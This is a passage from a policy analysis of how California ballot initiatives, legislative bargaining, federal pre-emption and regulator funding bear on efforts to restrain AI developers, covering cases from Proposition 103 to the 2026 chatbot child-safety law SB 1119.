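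So we can no longer safely say that money works better for blocking an initiative than for passing one. The experiment, the strongest single piece of evidence, found effects in both directions, but it tested only one group's mail in one state. It doesn't show how much difference another million dollars of television advertising makes after the first $99 million. Blocking is still easier for another reason. Klaus and colleagues report that voters in doubt tend to vote no, so an opponent only has to create doubt. The designer of an AI restraint should expect developers to be good at blocking it, and shouldn't count on voters to reject whatever the developers propose instead.

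### Propositions 40 and 42

California had both kinds of campaign at once in November 2026. A healthcare workers' union sponsored Proposition 40, a one-time tax of up to 5 percent on the assets of people worth more than $1 billion, mainly to replace federal money for health care. Technology billionaires paid for much of the opposition. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million, according to FOX LA's *California Prop. 40 fails*. The committee he supported also put two measures on the ballot. Proposition 41 would have required audits of programs funded by special taxes, and Proposition 42 banned new state taxes on personal property, including shares and business interests.

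Both were "poison pills". Under the constitution, if voters approve two conflicting measures at the same election, the one with more yes votes prevails. The billionaires could therefore have escaped the tax even if voters approved it, as long as one of their own measures got more yes votes.

The tax's opponents didn't need the poison pill, because voters rejected the tax itself. WFTV reports that 52 percent voted against it and that opponents had outspent supporters by ten to one. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026) put support for the ban at just over 51 percent, with about 96 percent of the votes counted, while Proposition 41 failed.

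The ten-to-one ratio depends on which sums one counts. HeadTopics' *Election results* gives the totals up to October 22 as $316 million for the billionaires' side, $33.4 million in support of the tax, and $22.7 million against the two rival measures. If the last two sums don't overlap, the overall ratio was about 5.6 to one.

It's hard to say whether the money decided the result. The political scientist James Adams, interviewed the day after the vote for Riquelmy's *California rebukes billionaire tax, voter ID measures*, thought Proposition 40 failed because Democrats were divided, and he discounted the advertising. Governor Newsom, Planned Parenthood and the state's medical association all opposed the tax. Proposition 41 is also some evidence against the power of money. Paviour's *Proposition 42 passes, creating new obstacle to future California wealth taxes* reports that the committee put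 $229 million into the two rival measures together, but stopped funding Proposition 41 in September. But a shift of about two points would have passed Proposition 40, and a campaign this lopsided could plausibly have had an effect of that size.

According to Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*, the rival measures also forced the union to spend most of its available money on signatures early in the year, leaving little for answering claims that the tax threatened ordinary people's retirement accounts. The campaign for Proposition 42 made retirement savings its main theme. Firefighters' and police groups were its public face, but billionaires supplied most of its money, which Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) put at $159 million in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*.

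Proposition 42 is a weaker commitment device than its sponsors might hope. The legislature can no longer pass a wealth tax on its own, but it had never seriously tried. Yu and colleagues note that the few wealth tax bills since 2020 all died in committee. The union can return in 2028 with one constitutional amendment that both repeals the ban and imposes the tax. It would need no more signatures than before, because Proposition 40 was also a constitutional amendment.

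AI developers have the same options. A campaign for an initiative to limit their models should expect a rival measure on the same ballot, perhaps a mild safety law with a friendly title and a clause that cancels the stricter measure. It should also expect the rival campaign to compete for signature gatherers, which raises their price for everyone. OpenAI's response to a children's safety initiative in 2025 began this way.

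### Insurance: a limit that courts enforced

Proposition 103 passed in 1988 with 51 percent of the vote, even though insurers spent more than $60 million that year fighting it and promoting their own measures, while its sponsors spent about $3 million. Voters rejected the insurers' main alternative by roughly three to one.

California's Proposition 103 ordered a 20 percent cut in insurance rates, made the insurance commissioner an elected official, and required insurers to get approval before raising rates to insure cars, homes and most other property. Any person who represents consumers, known as an intervenor, may challenge a proposed rate. If the intervenor makes a "substantial contribution" to the decision, the insurer that applied for the rate must pay reasonable fees for the intervenor's lawyers and experts. The commissioner must grant a hearing on request if the proposed increase for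 a personal policy is more than 7 percent.

No policyholder would hire an actuary to save $40 a year, but a consumer group will if the insurer has to pay the actuary whenever the group is right. This payment rule addresses the weakness in collective action that Olson described. It also avoids the problem Barkow found at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, where procedures meant for consumers ended up helping whoever could afford to use them.

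Courts have also enforced the limit on amendment. In 1990 the legislature exempted surety insurance (guarantees that a contractor will finish a job) from rate approval. The California Supreme Court struck down the exemption in *Amwest v. Wilson* (1995). Even presuming that the legislature had acted within its powers, the court could find no reasonable way in which exempting a whole line of insurance furthered the purposes of Proposition 103. In 2003 the legislature changed the rules on car insurance discounts in a way the insurer Mercury wanted, and an appeal court struck that down too. Mercury and its founder then took similar proposals to the voters in 2010 and 2012, and lost both times despite heavily outspending their opponents.

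Other parts of the record are more mixed. The courts softened the 20 percent cut so that insurers could still earn a fair return, and refunds of more than $1 billion took years to arrive. Insurers often ask for increases of 6.9 percent, just below the level that guarantees a hearing. Most of the intervenor fees have gone to Consumer Watchdog, which the initiative's author founded. The group claims to have saved policyholders billions of dollars, but such savings are measured as the difference between the rate an insurer requested and the rate it got, and an insurer that expects a challenge may ask for more than it needs.

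Critics also blame slow approvals for the shortage of home insurance after recent wildfires. State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, stopped taking new customers in May 2023. One of the insurers' main complaints was that they had to base rates on past losses and couldn't use models of future fire risk. Because that rule was in the commissioner's regulations, the commissioner was able to change it in 2024 without another vote. This is a modest reason to keep technical methods out of an initiative's text.

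An AI initiative could copy the intervenor system. If a developer had to show a regulator that a model was safe enough to release, outside researchers could contest the evidence and recover their costs from the developer if they found a real flaw. Unlike insurers' rate filings, which are public, developers' test results are often secret, and the system would work less well where they were.

### Privacy: protected from the legislature, then narrowed by the agency

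California's privacy law began with Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer who spent about $3 million to get a privacy initiative ready for the 2018 ballot. Technology and telecommunications companies opposed it. They had particular reason to fear a clause that would have required the votes of 70 percent of each house to amend the initiative. Legislators proposed that Mactaggart withdraw it if they passed a similar law first. Both houses passed the California Consumer Privacy Act without a single opposing vote on June 28, 2018, the last day he could withdraw.

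The bargain gave Californians the right to see what companies had collected about them and to forbid its sale. But the legislature could amend the law by a simple majority, and in 2019 the companies' lobbyists supported a series of bills to weaken it. Most of these failed or were narrowed, but Mactaggart decided that the law would never be secure if it was left to the legislature. He returned to the ballot with Proposition 24, which 56 percent of voters approved in November 2020.

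Proposition 24 allowed the legislature to amend the law by simple majority, but only in ways that further consumer privacy. The legislature can therefore strengthen the law with little more than an ordinary bill, but a bill that weakens it is open to challenge in court. The measure also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, run by a five-member board appointed by the governor and three other authorities. It guaranteed the agency $5 million in its first year and $10 million in every later year, adjusted for the cost of living, so legislators who disliked the agency's decisions couldn't cut off its funding.

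Companies still had room to lobby because Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" without defining the term. The agency's early drafts covered any software that substantially helped a person make an important decision, such as whom to hire, as well as some advertising and the training of AI systems. Business groups objected to the cost. Some legislators told the agency it was exceeding its powers, and Newsom wrote to the board in April 2025 to urge restraint.

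The board yielded in May and adopted the final rules in July 2025. They apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The board also removed behavioral advertising from the rules' scope and deleted explicit references to artificial intelligence. Agency staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

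This looks like corrosive capture, and the industry certainly acted with intent, but it would be hard to prove by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Elected officials publicly asked for the change, and Mactaggart himself, by then a board member, had voted against advancing the broader draft because he thought it went too far. The episode does show that an amendment limit and a guaranteed budget did not protect the agency's discretion. An employer can now avoid the rules by having a person make the final decision, if that person understands the software's output and has authority to overrule it. The board could not have narrowed the definition of the technology this way if the sponsors had written one into the initiative, though a definition from 2020 would probably have fitted the chatbots and agents of 2026 badly.

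### Gig work: the industry binds the legislature

In 2019 the California legislature passed a law that would have made many drivers for Uber, Lyft and similar companies employees, with rights to a minimum wage and sick pay. The companies wrote Proposition 22 to keep the drivers as independent contractors with a smaller set of guaranteed benefits. They spent about $200 million, roughly ten times what the opposing unions spent, and 59 percent of voters approved it in November 2020. The companies had passed a law they wanted, which economic interest groups should rarely manage under Gerber's theory.

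The seven-eighths threshold made it nearly impossible for the legislature to undo the companies' victory. The companies tried to extend this protection by defining laws on certain subjects as amendments, including any law that let an organization bargain for drivers. Drivers and a union sued. A trial judge threw out the whole measure in 2021, but an appeal court restored nearly all of it in 2023. According to Daily Journal's *Modification*, the appeal court struck the clauses that defined amendments because they intruded on the powers of both the legislature and the courts. The state supreme court upheld the rest in 2024.

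Without those clauses, a law allowing ride-hailing drivers to unionize no longer needed 70 votes in the Assembly, and Newsom signed one in October 2025. Uber and Lyft accepted it as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance they had to carry. So an initiative's sponsors can require a very large majority to amend their own law, but they can't extend that requirement to laws on related subjects. The same limit would apply to an AI company that wrote a weak safety law and tried to make it govern the whole field.

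### Switzerland's renewable ban

Switzerland offers the nearest precedent for a popular vote to halt a technology. Swiss citizens can propose a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, and it passes if a majority of both voters and cantons (the Swiss states) approve. On November 27, 2005, 55.7 percent of voters and every canton approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops and keeping modified animals for farming. The government and parliament had recommended a no vote. The moratorium allowed research trials and imports of modified food to continue.

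The vote bound parliament for those five years only. Parliament has since extended the moratorium by ordinary law five times: to 2013, then to the end of 2017, 2021, 2025 and 2030. The restraint began as a temporary pause and will have lasted a quarter of a century by then. Opponents could have let it lapse at any renewal by winning one vote in parliament, so its survival is more impressive than that of a law that stayed in force because nobody repealed it.

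The vote may not have caused the later renewals. Many Swiss farmers like to sell their produce as free of genetic modification, so an organized group with money at stake supports the ban. The ban also costs the industry little. Syngenta, a large seed and chemicals company, has its headquarters in Basel, but Swiss fields are a tiny part of its market. A moratorium on training AI models in California would disrupt the main business of companies based there, and they would fight each renewal much harder.

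The moratorium also shows the danger of preserving a mistake. Parliament had justified the first extension partly by the need to wait for a national research program. In 2012 the program reported finding no harm to health or the environment from the modified plants it examined, but parliament extended the ban anyway. Supporters can reply that parliament was also considering consumer preference and the difficulty of keeping modified and ordinary crops apart. The government has since proposed a separate approval route for plants bred with newer gene-editing methods. An expiry date is attractive for AI restraints because it requires a later legislature to review the evidence, but the Swiss case shows that the legislature may still renew them for other reasons.

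### What can still undo a state initiative

Under the US Constitution, federal law displaces conflicting state law, whether a legislature or the voters passed it. Congress could override an AI initiative however large its margin of victory, and even a state constitutional amendment gives no protection. All the devices in this section guard against California's state government, so an industry that can't win there has an obvious reason to lobby Congress. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, says technology companies have complained about a "patchwork" of state laws ever since Californians adopted their privacy initiative in 2020.

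In early December 2026 no federal statute pre-empted state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to pre-empt state laws it considered too burdensome, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override some state requirements by implication.

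An executive order can't repeal a state law, but pressure from Washington can still affect it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a weaker law based on notices. A ballot initiative has some advantage because a nervous legislature couldn't have rewritten it so easily.

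The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft by the same sponsors went further. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would have pre-empted state laws on how developers build models, under a clause that would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

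In November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed "floor pre-emption". A federal floor overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in place, whereas a federal ceiling overrides the stricter ones too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

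The industry has a serious argument for a single standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, told a panel in December that states may define AI products differently and that small firms will find the differences hardest to manage. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replying to the idea of a three-year bar on state laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The trade association's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 deserves less weight because it rests on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

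Pre-emption in the next two years looks less likely than it did in the summer. From January the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a federal floor through the House, but it would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. A ceiling would need Democratic votes, and the party's leading bill no longer includes one. Deadlock usually helps opponents of regulation, but on pre-emption it helps the states, because the industry is now the side that needs to pass a bill.

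That protection lasts only as long as the deadlock, so sponsors of a state initiative should consider which kinds of law Congress has tended to spare. The FRONTIER Act exempts laws that apply to everyone, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and the terms on which a state buys software. An initiative that made developers liable for certain harms under general law, or that barred the state from buying unaudited models, would have a better chance of surviving than one that created a new reporting duty for developers. The bill as introduced would bar states from legislating on three subjects, which don't include direct limits on which models a developer may release, though the three-year clause in the earlier draft might well have covered such limits.

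## Ballot initiatives used as a bargaining threat

An initiative can change the law without reaching the ballot. In California, its sponsors can offer to withdraw it in return for a bill until the state certifies it for the ballot. The deadline for the November 2026 ballot was June 25. Two days earlier, LAist's *California leaders yet to reach deal* (2026) reported that Democrats were making deals with interest groups to keep controversial measures off the ballot.

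California made this bargaining easier in 2014 by letting sponsors withdraw an initiative after handing in their signatures. They can now collect the signatures first and negotiate once it is clear that the measure will reach the ballot. Alastair Mactaggart got his privacy law this way in 2018. An industry can make the same threat as its critics. On the day Mactaggart got his law, the soft drink industry dropped an initiative that would have made it harder for cities to raise any tax, because the legislature had agreed to ban new local soda taxes until 2031.

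### What makes the threat credible

Suppose an initiative has probability *p* of becoming law, would cost the industry *D* if it did, and would cost the industry *F* to fight. The industry should prefer a negotiated law with cost *L* when

*L* < *pD* + *F*.

For example, if an initiative would cost AI developers $1 billion, has a 50 percent chance of passing and would take $100 million to fight, the developers should accept any bill that costs them less than $600 million (0.5 × $1 billion + $100 million).

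Sponsors first need money for signatures, because a measure that won't qualify for the ballot can't pass, and nobody has to spend anything fighting it. Favorable polls persuade the industry that the measure is likely to pass. A harsher text would do the industry more damage if it passed, but a text that alarms voters is less likely to pass. The industry has no reason to settle unless the initiative would be worse for it than the bill on offer.

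The industry can weaken the threat by filing a rival measure. If the rival cuts the initiative's chances from 50 percent to 20 percent, the developers in the example should accept only a bill that costs them less than $300 million. The rival may have this effect without reaching the ballot. Sponsors also weaken their position if they let the industry see that they can't afford a campaign or would rather not run one.

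Refusing to settle is also risky. The union behind California's billionaire tax took it to a vote in 2026 and lost, and voters banned such taxes in the same election.

### The nuclear laws of 1976

California's limit on new nuclear reactors grew out of a failed initiative. Proposition 15, on the June 1976 ballot, would have restricted new reactors and forced existing ones to cut their output unless the owners accepted full liability for accidents and two-thirds of the legislature found the reactors' safety systems and waste storage effective.

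An Assembly committee studied Proposition 15 and its alternatives, and the legislature passed three milder bills shortly before the vote. The most important one barred new reactors until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste permanently. The limits did not apply to reactors already running or under construction. Voters then rejected the proposition by about two to one.

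The sponsors never withdrew their measure, so this was not a bargain like the privacy deal. The initiative pressured the legislature to act, but the legislature's bills also gave undecided voters a reason to reject the stricter measure. Legislators would probably respond to a strict AI initiative in the same way.

The milder law may also have been the only one that could survive a court challenge. Two utilities argued that federal law pre-empted it, and in 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled against them in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. The Court held that only the federal government may regulate nuclear plants for radiation safety, but that states may decide whether the plants make economic sense. It accepted that California was worried about the cost of reactors with nowhere to send their waste. Proposition 15 rested much more openly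 on safety, so a court could well have struck it down. Sponsors of an AI restraint should consider which stated purpose would best survive a pre-emption claim.

The moratorium was still in force in 2025 because the United States had no permanent site for high-level waste and bills to exempt small reactors had failed. But for a long time it prevented little, because utilities throughout the country stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, even in states without a moratorium.

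### From a veto to a merger

The AI case began with AB 1064, a 2025 bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, sponsored it. The bill concerned companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can keep up a humanlike relationship with a user. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have barred companies from offering one to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of behaviors such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit conversation.

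Technology trade groups objected that the definition covered general-purpose chatbots and that no developer could prove such a system incapable of these things. They argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from using these chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom gave much the same reason when he vetoed the bill in October 2025. He had just signed SB 243, a narrower bill by Senator Steve Padilla that required suicide-prevention protocols and reminders that the user was talking to a machine. Newsom promised in his veto message to work with legislators on another bill the next year.

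Common Sense Media filed an initiative on October 22, and OpenAI filed its own on December 5. KFI AM 640's *OpenAI Proposes AI Safety Ballot Measure in California* (2025) describes OpenAI's measure as a response to the first. It mostly restated SB 243, but it could have cancelled Common Sense Media's stricter measure by getting more yes votes. Padilla called OpenAI's measure deceptive, according to ArcaMax.

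On January 9, 2026, the two organizations announced that they had merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the act's author and called it the strongest measure of its kind in the country. Its chief executive, James Steyer, said the merger would spare voters the confusion of competing measures. The new text kept many protections, including age checks, parental controls, independent audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children. But CalMatters and Axios found that it had lost some of the provisions companies had most reason to fear.

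| Common Sense Media's initiative, October 2025 | Merged initiative, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Families could sue, with damages set by the statute | Only the attorney general could enforce the act |
| Minors could not use chatbots capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk | Minors could use chatbots with filters and protective settings |
| Students could not use smartphones during the school day | No rule on phones |

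Steyer told reporters that he hoped the legislature would quickly pass something similar, which "would save us a lot of money". Legislators could tell from this candid remark that he would rather not run the campaign. The merger affected his bargaining position more, because OpenAI had no reason to make concessions to avoid a measure it supported. The initiative now put pressure mainly on other AI companies and on legislators who wanted to keep control of the subject.

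John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, was puzzled that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI first, without the groups that had been lobbying beside it. Sponsors usually begin with a very strong text and use it to negotiate with the legislature, he said in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

### Whether the initiative would have blocked stronger laws

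On February 4, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) sent legislators a long list of objections on behalf of eight advocacy groups. They pointed out that the measure defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury, which left out emotional distress. The attorney general could have sought at most $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if it was willful, and only for procedural breaches. They also read the text as barring class actions over harm to children from AI under any law, including existing ones.

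Their most relevant objection concerned later amendments. The legislature could have changed the act only by a two-thirds vote, and only in ways that were consistent with its purposes and furthered them. Bennett and colleagues said this would give AI developers certainty but harm the public, since nobody knew what new risks chatbots would bring. Bennett suspected this was why OpenAI had wanted a deal.

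The two-thirds rule alone would have been a small obstacle. Fourteen of the 40 senators could have blocked a stricter law, but Democrats held three-quarters of the seats in each house, and the Senate passed its own chatbot bill in 2026 by 39 votes to 0. The condition that amendments further the initiative's purpose was a more serious threat. If the legislature had later allowed families to bring class actions, a company could have argued that the change contradicted that purpose. Insurers had lost to that kind of argument over Proposition 103, but here it would have helped AI companies. A modest initiative could therefore have blocked a stricter law unless supporters of the stricter law went back to the voters.

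Common Sense Media did not answer these points directly. It replied that the measure would be the strongest and most comprehensive law of its kind, whether voters or legislators passed it. Steyer defended the merger as strategy and said he would use any political tool that got children most of what he wanted for them. A better defense is that the same threshold would have stopped companies from lobbying the legislature to weaken the act. But that protection is worth less when the law is weaker, and OpenAI's bargaining had just weakened this one.

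Some of the criticism was overstated. Padilla called the merger a breakthrough but objected that the initiative would amend the state constitution, and CalMatters reported the higher signature requirement for constitutional amendments. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) treats it as a statutory initiative, and the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) amends the state's Business and Professions Code. The legislature could therefore have amended it without another popular vote. The February letter's claim that OpenAI would probably be exempt from the privacy rules as a nonprofit also looks doubtful, because California and Delaware had already agreed to let OpenAI restructure its business as a public benefit corporation.

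### Adam's Law

Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the initiative on hold early in 2026. Legislators took up the subject in two matching bills, and Newsom signed one of them, Padilla's SB 1119, on September 10. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents have sued OpenAI. Most of the law's requirements take effect on July 1, 2027.

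The law differs from both the vetoed bill and the merged initiative on several important points.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Merged initiative (on hold) | SB 1119 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for minors | Only if not foreseeably capable of listed behaviors | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards |
| Harm covered | A list that includes self-harm, disordered eating and excessive flattery | "Severe harm", meaning significant physical injury | Physical, financial and severe psychological harm, privacy intrusions, unlawful discrimination |
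| Who may sue | Attorney general and individuals | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and injured children or their parents |
| Age checks | From 2027, treat users as minors unless reasonably found to be adults | Estimate ages, with the company's own system if it prefers | Determine ages, or protect every user as a minor |
| Changes by the legislature | Majority | Two-thirds, and the change must further the act's purposes | Majority |

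SB 1119 restores the right to sue from Common Sense Media's first initiative, but not its bans on certain chatbots and on phones at school. It's also more permissive than AB 1064, because a company may offer a risky chatbot to children if it takes reasonable measures against the risks. But it adds many requirements that AB 1064 lacked. A company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must submit to independent audits. By default, a child can use the chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

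A company that excludes minors avoids most of the law's requirements, but Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that it must still determine its users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, therefore slightly overstates the exemption when she reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it does not allow users under 18.

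### Did the threat strengthen the law?

The initiative influenced the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators, describes the two bills as attempts to build on the initiative's proposed framework. Audits are the clearest example. The trade group TechNet told the committee that an early version of SB 243 had required outside audits and that legislators removed the requirement after the industry objected. OpenAI then backed an initiative that required audits, and SB 1119 included the requirement again. It's harder for an industry to call audits unworkable when one of its largest companies has already accepted them.

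But a new bill was probably coming anyway, since Newsom had promised one in his veto message before anybody filed an initiative. Pressure also came from several families who had sued AI companies over the deaths of their children, and from the attorneys general of 42 states, who in December 2025 urged the companies to adopt a long list of safeguards, including independent audits. The Senate voted 39 to 0 for the bill, which makes it hard to argue that it needed an outside threat to pass.

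The timing also makes it less likely that the ballot threat influenced the final votes on SB 1119. The legislature passed the 2018 privacy bill just in time for Mactaggart to withdraw his initiative, but the final votes on SB 1119 took place on August 31, 2026, more than two months after the ballot deadline and even longer after the sponsors had paused their campaign. The sponsors could have filed again for 2028, but a threat that distant gives legislators little reason to hurry.

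Companies won several concessions after the ballot deadline passed. The June 25 text required companies to send every audit report to the attorney general. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) explains that under the enacted law, the attorney general may obtain a report only on request and for cause. The June text also gave companies 12 hours to notify a linked parent if a child faced a substantial risk of any covered harm. The final version applies to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and lets the company either notify the parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The committee had described the risk assessments as annual, which the industry opposed. The law now requires them only before a new or substantially changed release.

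The initiative was no longer a threat, which may explain these concessions, but ordinary end-of-session bargaining produces similar results. The legislature also kept provisions that the industry disliked more, such as the right to sue and the daily time limits. The initiative can't explain the right to sue, because the merged text had dropped it. SB 243 and AB 1064 already let injured users sue, so legislators seem to have followed their own earlier practice.

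OpenAI's change of position complicates this further. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. A year later its representatives were negotiating the details of SB 1119 with the bill's authors, at times intensely according to Forlini's sources, and the company publicly supported the bill on the day Newsom signed it (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). The first initiative may have caused this change by threatening something worse. But the lawsuits could also have caused it, in which case OpenAI's support for the merged initiative would be another result of the change.

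The merged initiative may have strengthened the law by drawing criticism. Bennett and colleagues told legislators they hoped it would inform more thorough proposals that session. Two of their main complaints were the initiative's narrow definition of harm and its lack of private lawsuits, and SB 1119 addresses both. If the criticism did strengthen the law, the initiative helped because critics found it too weak, and future sponsors could not rely on that as a strategy.

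The initiative probably supplied part of the law's outline and made some industry opposition harder to sustain. The evidence doesn't show that it made the final law stricter than what legislators would have passed without it. A better test would be a case where the industry opposed both the initiative and the bill, the sponsors had enough signatures, and the legislature acted just before the deadline. The 2018 privacy deal comes much closer to this than Adam's Law does.

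The legislature can also amend SB 1119 by a simple majority, the same weakness that led Mactaggart to go back to the voters. Advocates may add protections as chatbots change, and companies may lobby to remove the time limits before they take effect.

### Initiatives without money behind them

The chatbot measures concerned children's use of a product. Alexander Oldham, a San Francisco Bay Area resident, filed two initiatives in December 2025 that would have gone much further. One would have created an AI Safety Commission with the power to license AI companies, audit them and refuse them permission to expand what their systems can do, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. The other would have created a commission to approve each company's plan for serving the public interest. The licensing initiative comes closer to restraining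 frontier development than anything in SB 1119.

Oldham had no campaign and no experience of running one. In a Politico interview summarized by SFist, he said he had written the texts himself with help from chatbots and only wanted to raise awareness. OpenAI looked into his background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic. His mother was also friends with, and had invested with, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI.

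OpenAI filed a complaint with the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign finance watchdog, asking it to investigate these connections. OpenAI also questioned whether Oldham had links to another group with an AI initiative. Oldham said that he and his stepsister had not been close for 20 years, that her job was a coincidence, and that he had never heard of the other group. Anthropic said it had no part in the measures and opposed them. Oldham withdrew both measures, saying he did so "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI".

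OpenAI had a legitimate interest in knowing who was behind the proposals. A competitor could hide its own campaign behind an apparent amateur, which is why California requires political committees to disclose their donors. The known facts don't show that a competitor did this, or that OpenAI threatened Oldham with anything beyond the complaint. Still, filing an official complaint costs a large company almost nothing, while a private citizen may need a lawyer to answer it. The episode shows how easily a company can discourage a sponsor who has no organization, even if it stays within the law.

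The other group was the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Poornima Ramarao filed its initiative. Her son, Suchir Balaji, had worked at OpenAI and become a whistleblower before his death. The initiative would have created a state board with power to reverse a charitable research organization's conversion to a for-profit company. The board could have reversed conversions as far back as January 1, 2024, including OpenAI's restructuring.

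A measure that could undo the structure of OpenAI, one of the world's most valuable companies, would score very high on *D*, the cost to the industry if it passed. But its sponsors lacked the money to make passage likely, so they had almost nothing to bargain with. Ballotpedia (2025) found an open letter on the campaign's website asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other wealthy people to fund the campaign. The initiative seems never to have reached the ballot.

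## Who pays the regulator and who can dismiss its head

If voters or legislators create an AI regulator, developers that failed to stop the law can still lobby for a small budget or a compliant director. Few people outside the industry follow either subject.

### Four sources of money

An appropriation is money that a legislature grants an agency, usually a year at a time. A company pays a user fee for a particular service, such as a review of its application. A levy is a compulsory periodic charge on every firm in a sector. Some agencies receive revenue under a standing law, outside the annual budget.

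| Source | Who can cut it | What the regulator must do to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, every year | Satisfy the legislators who write the budget |
| User fee | The legislature, when the fee law expires; applicants, by applying less | Deliver the service at the speed it promised |
| Sector levy | The legislature; firms, if they can move to another regulator | Keep firms under its supervision and defend its charges |
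| Revenue outside the annual budget | The legislature, by changing the standing law; the agency's own head, if the head must ask for it | Have a head who wants the money |

Appropriations give legislators the closest control over a regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025) explains that Congress can use them to reallocate an agency's money, or to require or forbid particular activities, including rulemaking. Congress could do the same by amending the agency's founding law, but the budget process gives the agency's opponents a new chance every year.

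That control has a democratic purpose. The Congressional Research Service points out that financial regulation involves political trade-offs as well as expertise. AI regulation does too, and an agency with its own money answers less to elected officials. The case for funding agencies from other sources rests on Barkow's argument that pressure on some of them comes overwhelmingly from one side.

A regulator funded by industry fees can still depend on legislators for its budget. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it licenses, but it can spend only what Congress appropriates each year.

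### What drug makers get for their fees

Drug makers have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications since 1992. Reviews then took roughly two years, and the companies were willing to pay for more reviewers. In fiscal year 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Fees now cover about two-thirds of what the agency spends on regulating human drugs.

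The fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the drug makers' trade associations over the size of the fees and what it will do in return. It lists its commitments in a letter to Congress, which then passes a new law. The main commitments are deadlines. The FDA aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority applications within six. For most new drugs, these periods begin after an initial 60-day check. The agency must also consult patient and consumer groups and publish minutes of its talks with the industry.

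The FDA keeps an application fee even if it rejects the drug, so no single decision affects its income. It faces pressure when the fees are due for renewal, because without a new law it would have to dismiss many of its reviewers. In 2022 Congress renewed the fees on the last day before they expired.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the FDA's review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by their makers for safety reasons. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

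FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they did not find the pattern in the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and maintained their conclusion. The two ratios above come from the uncorrected data, so they are not reliable estimates. They were also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8 because withdrawals are rare.

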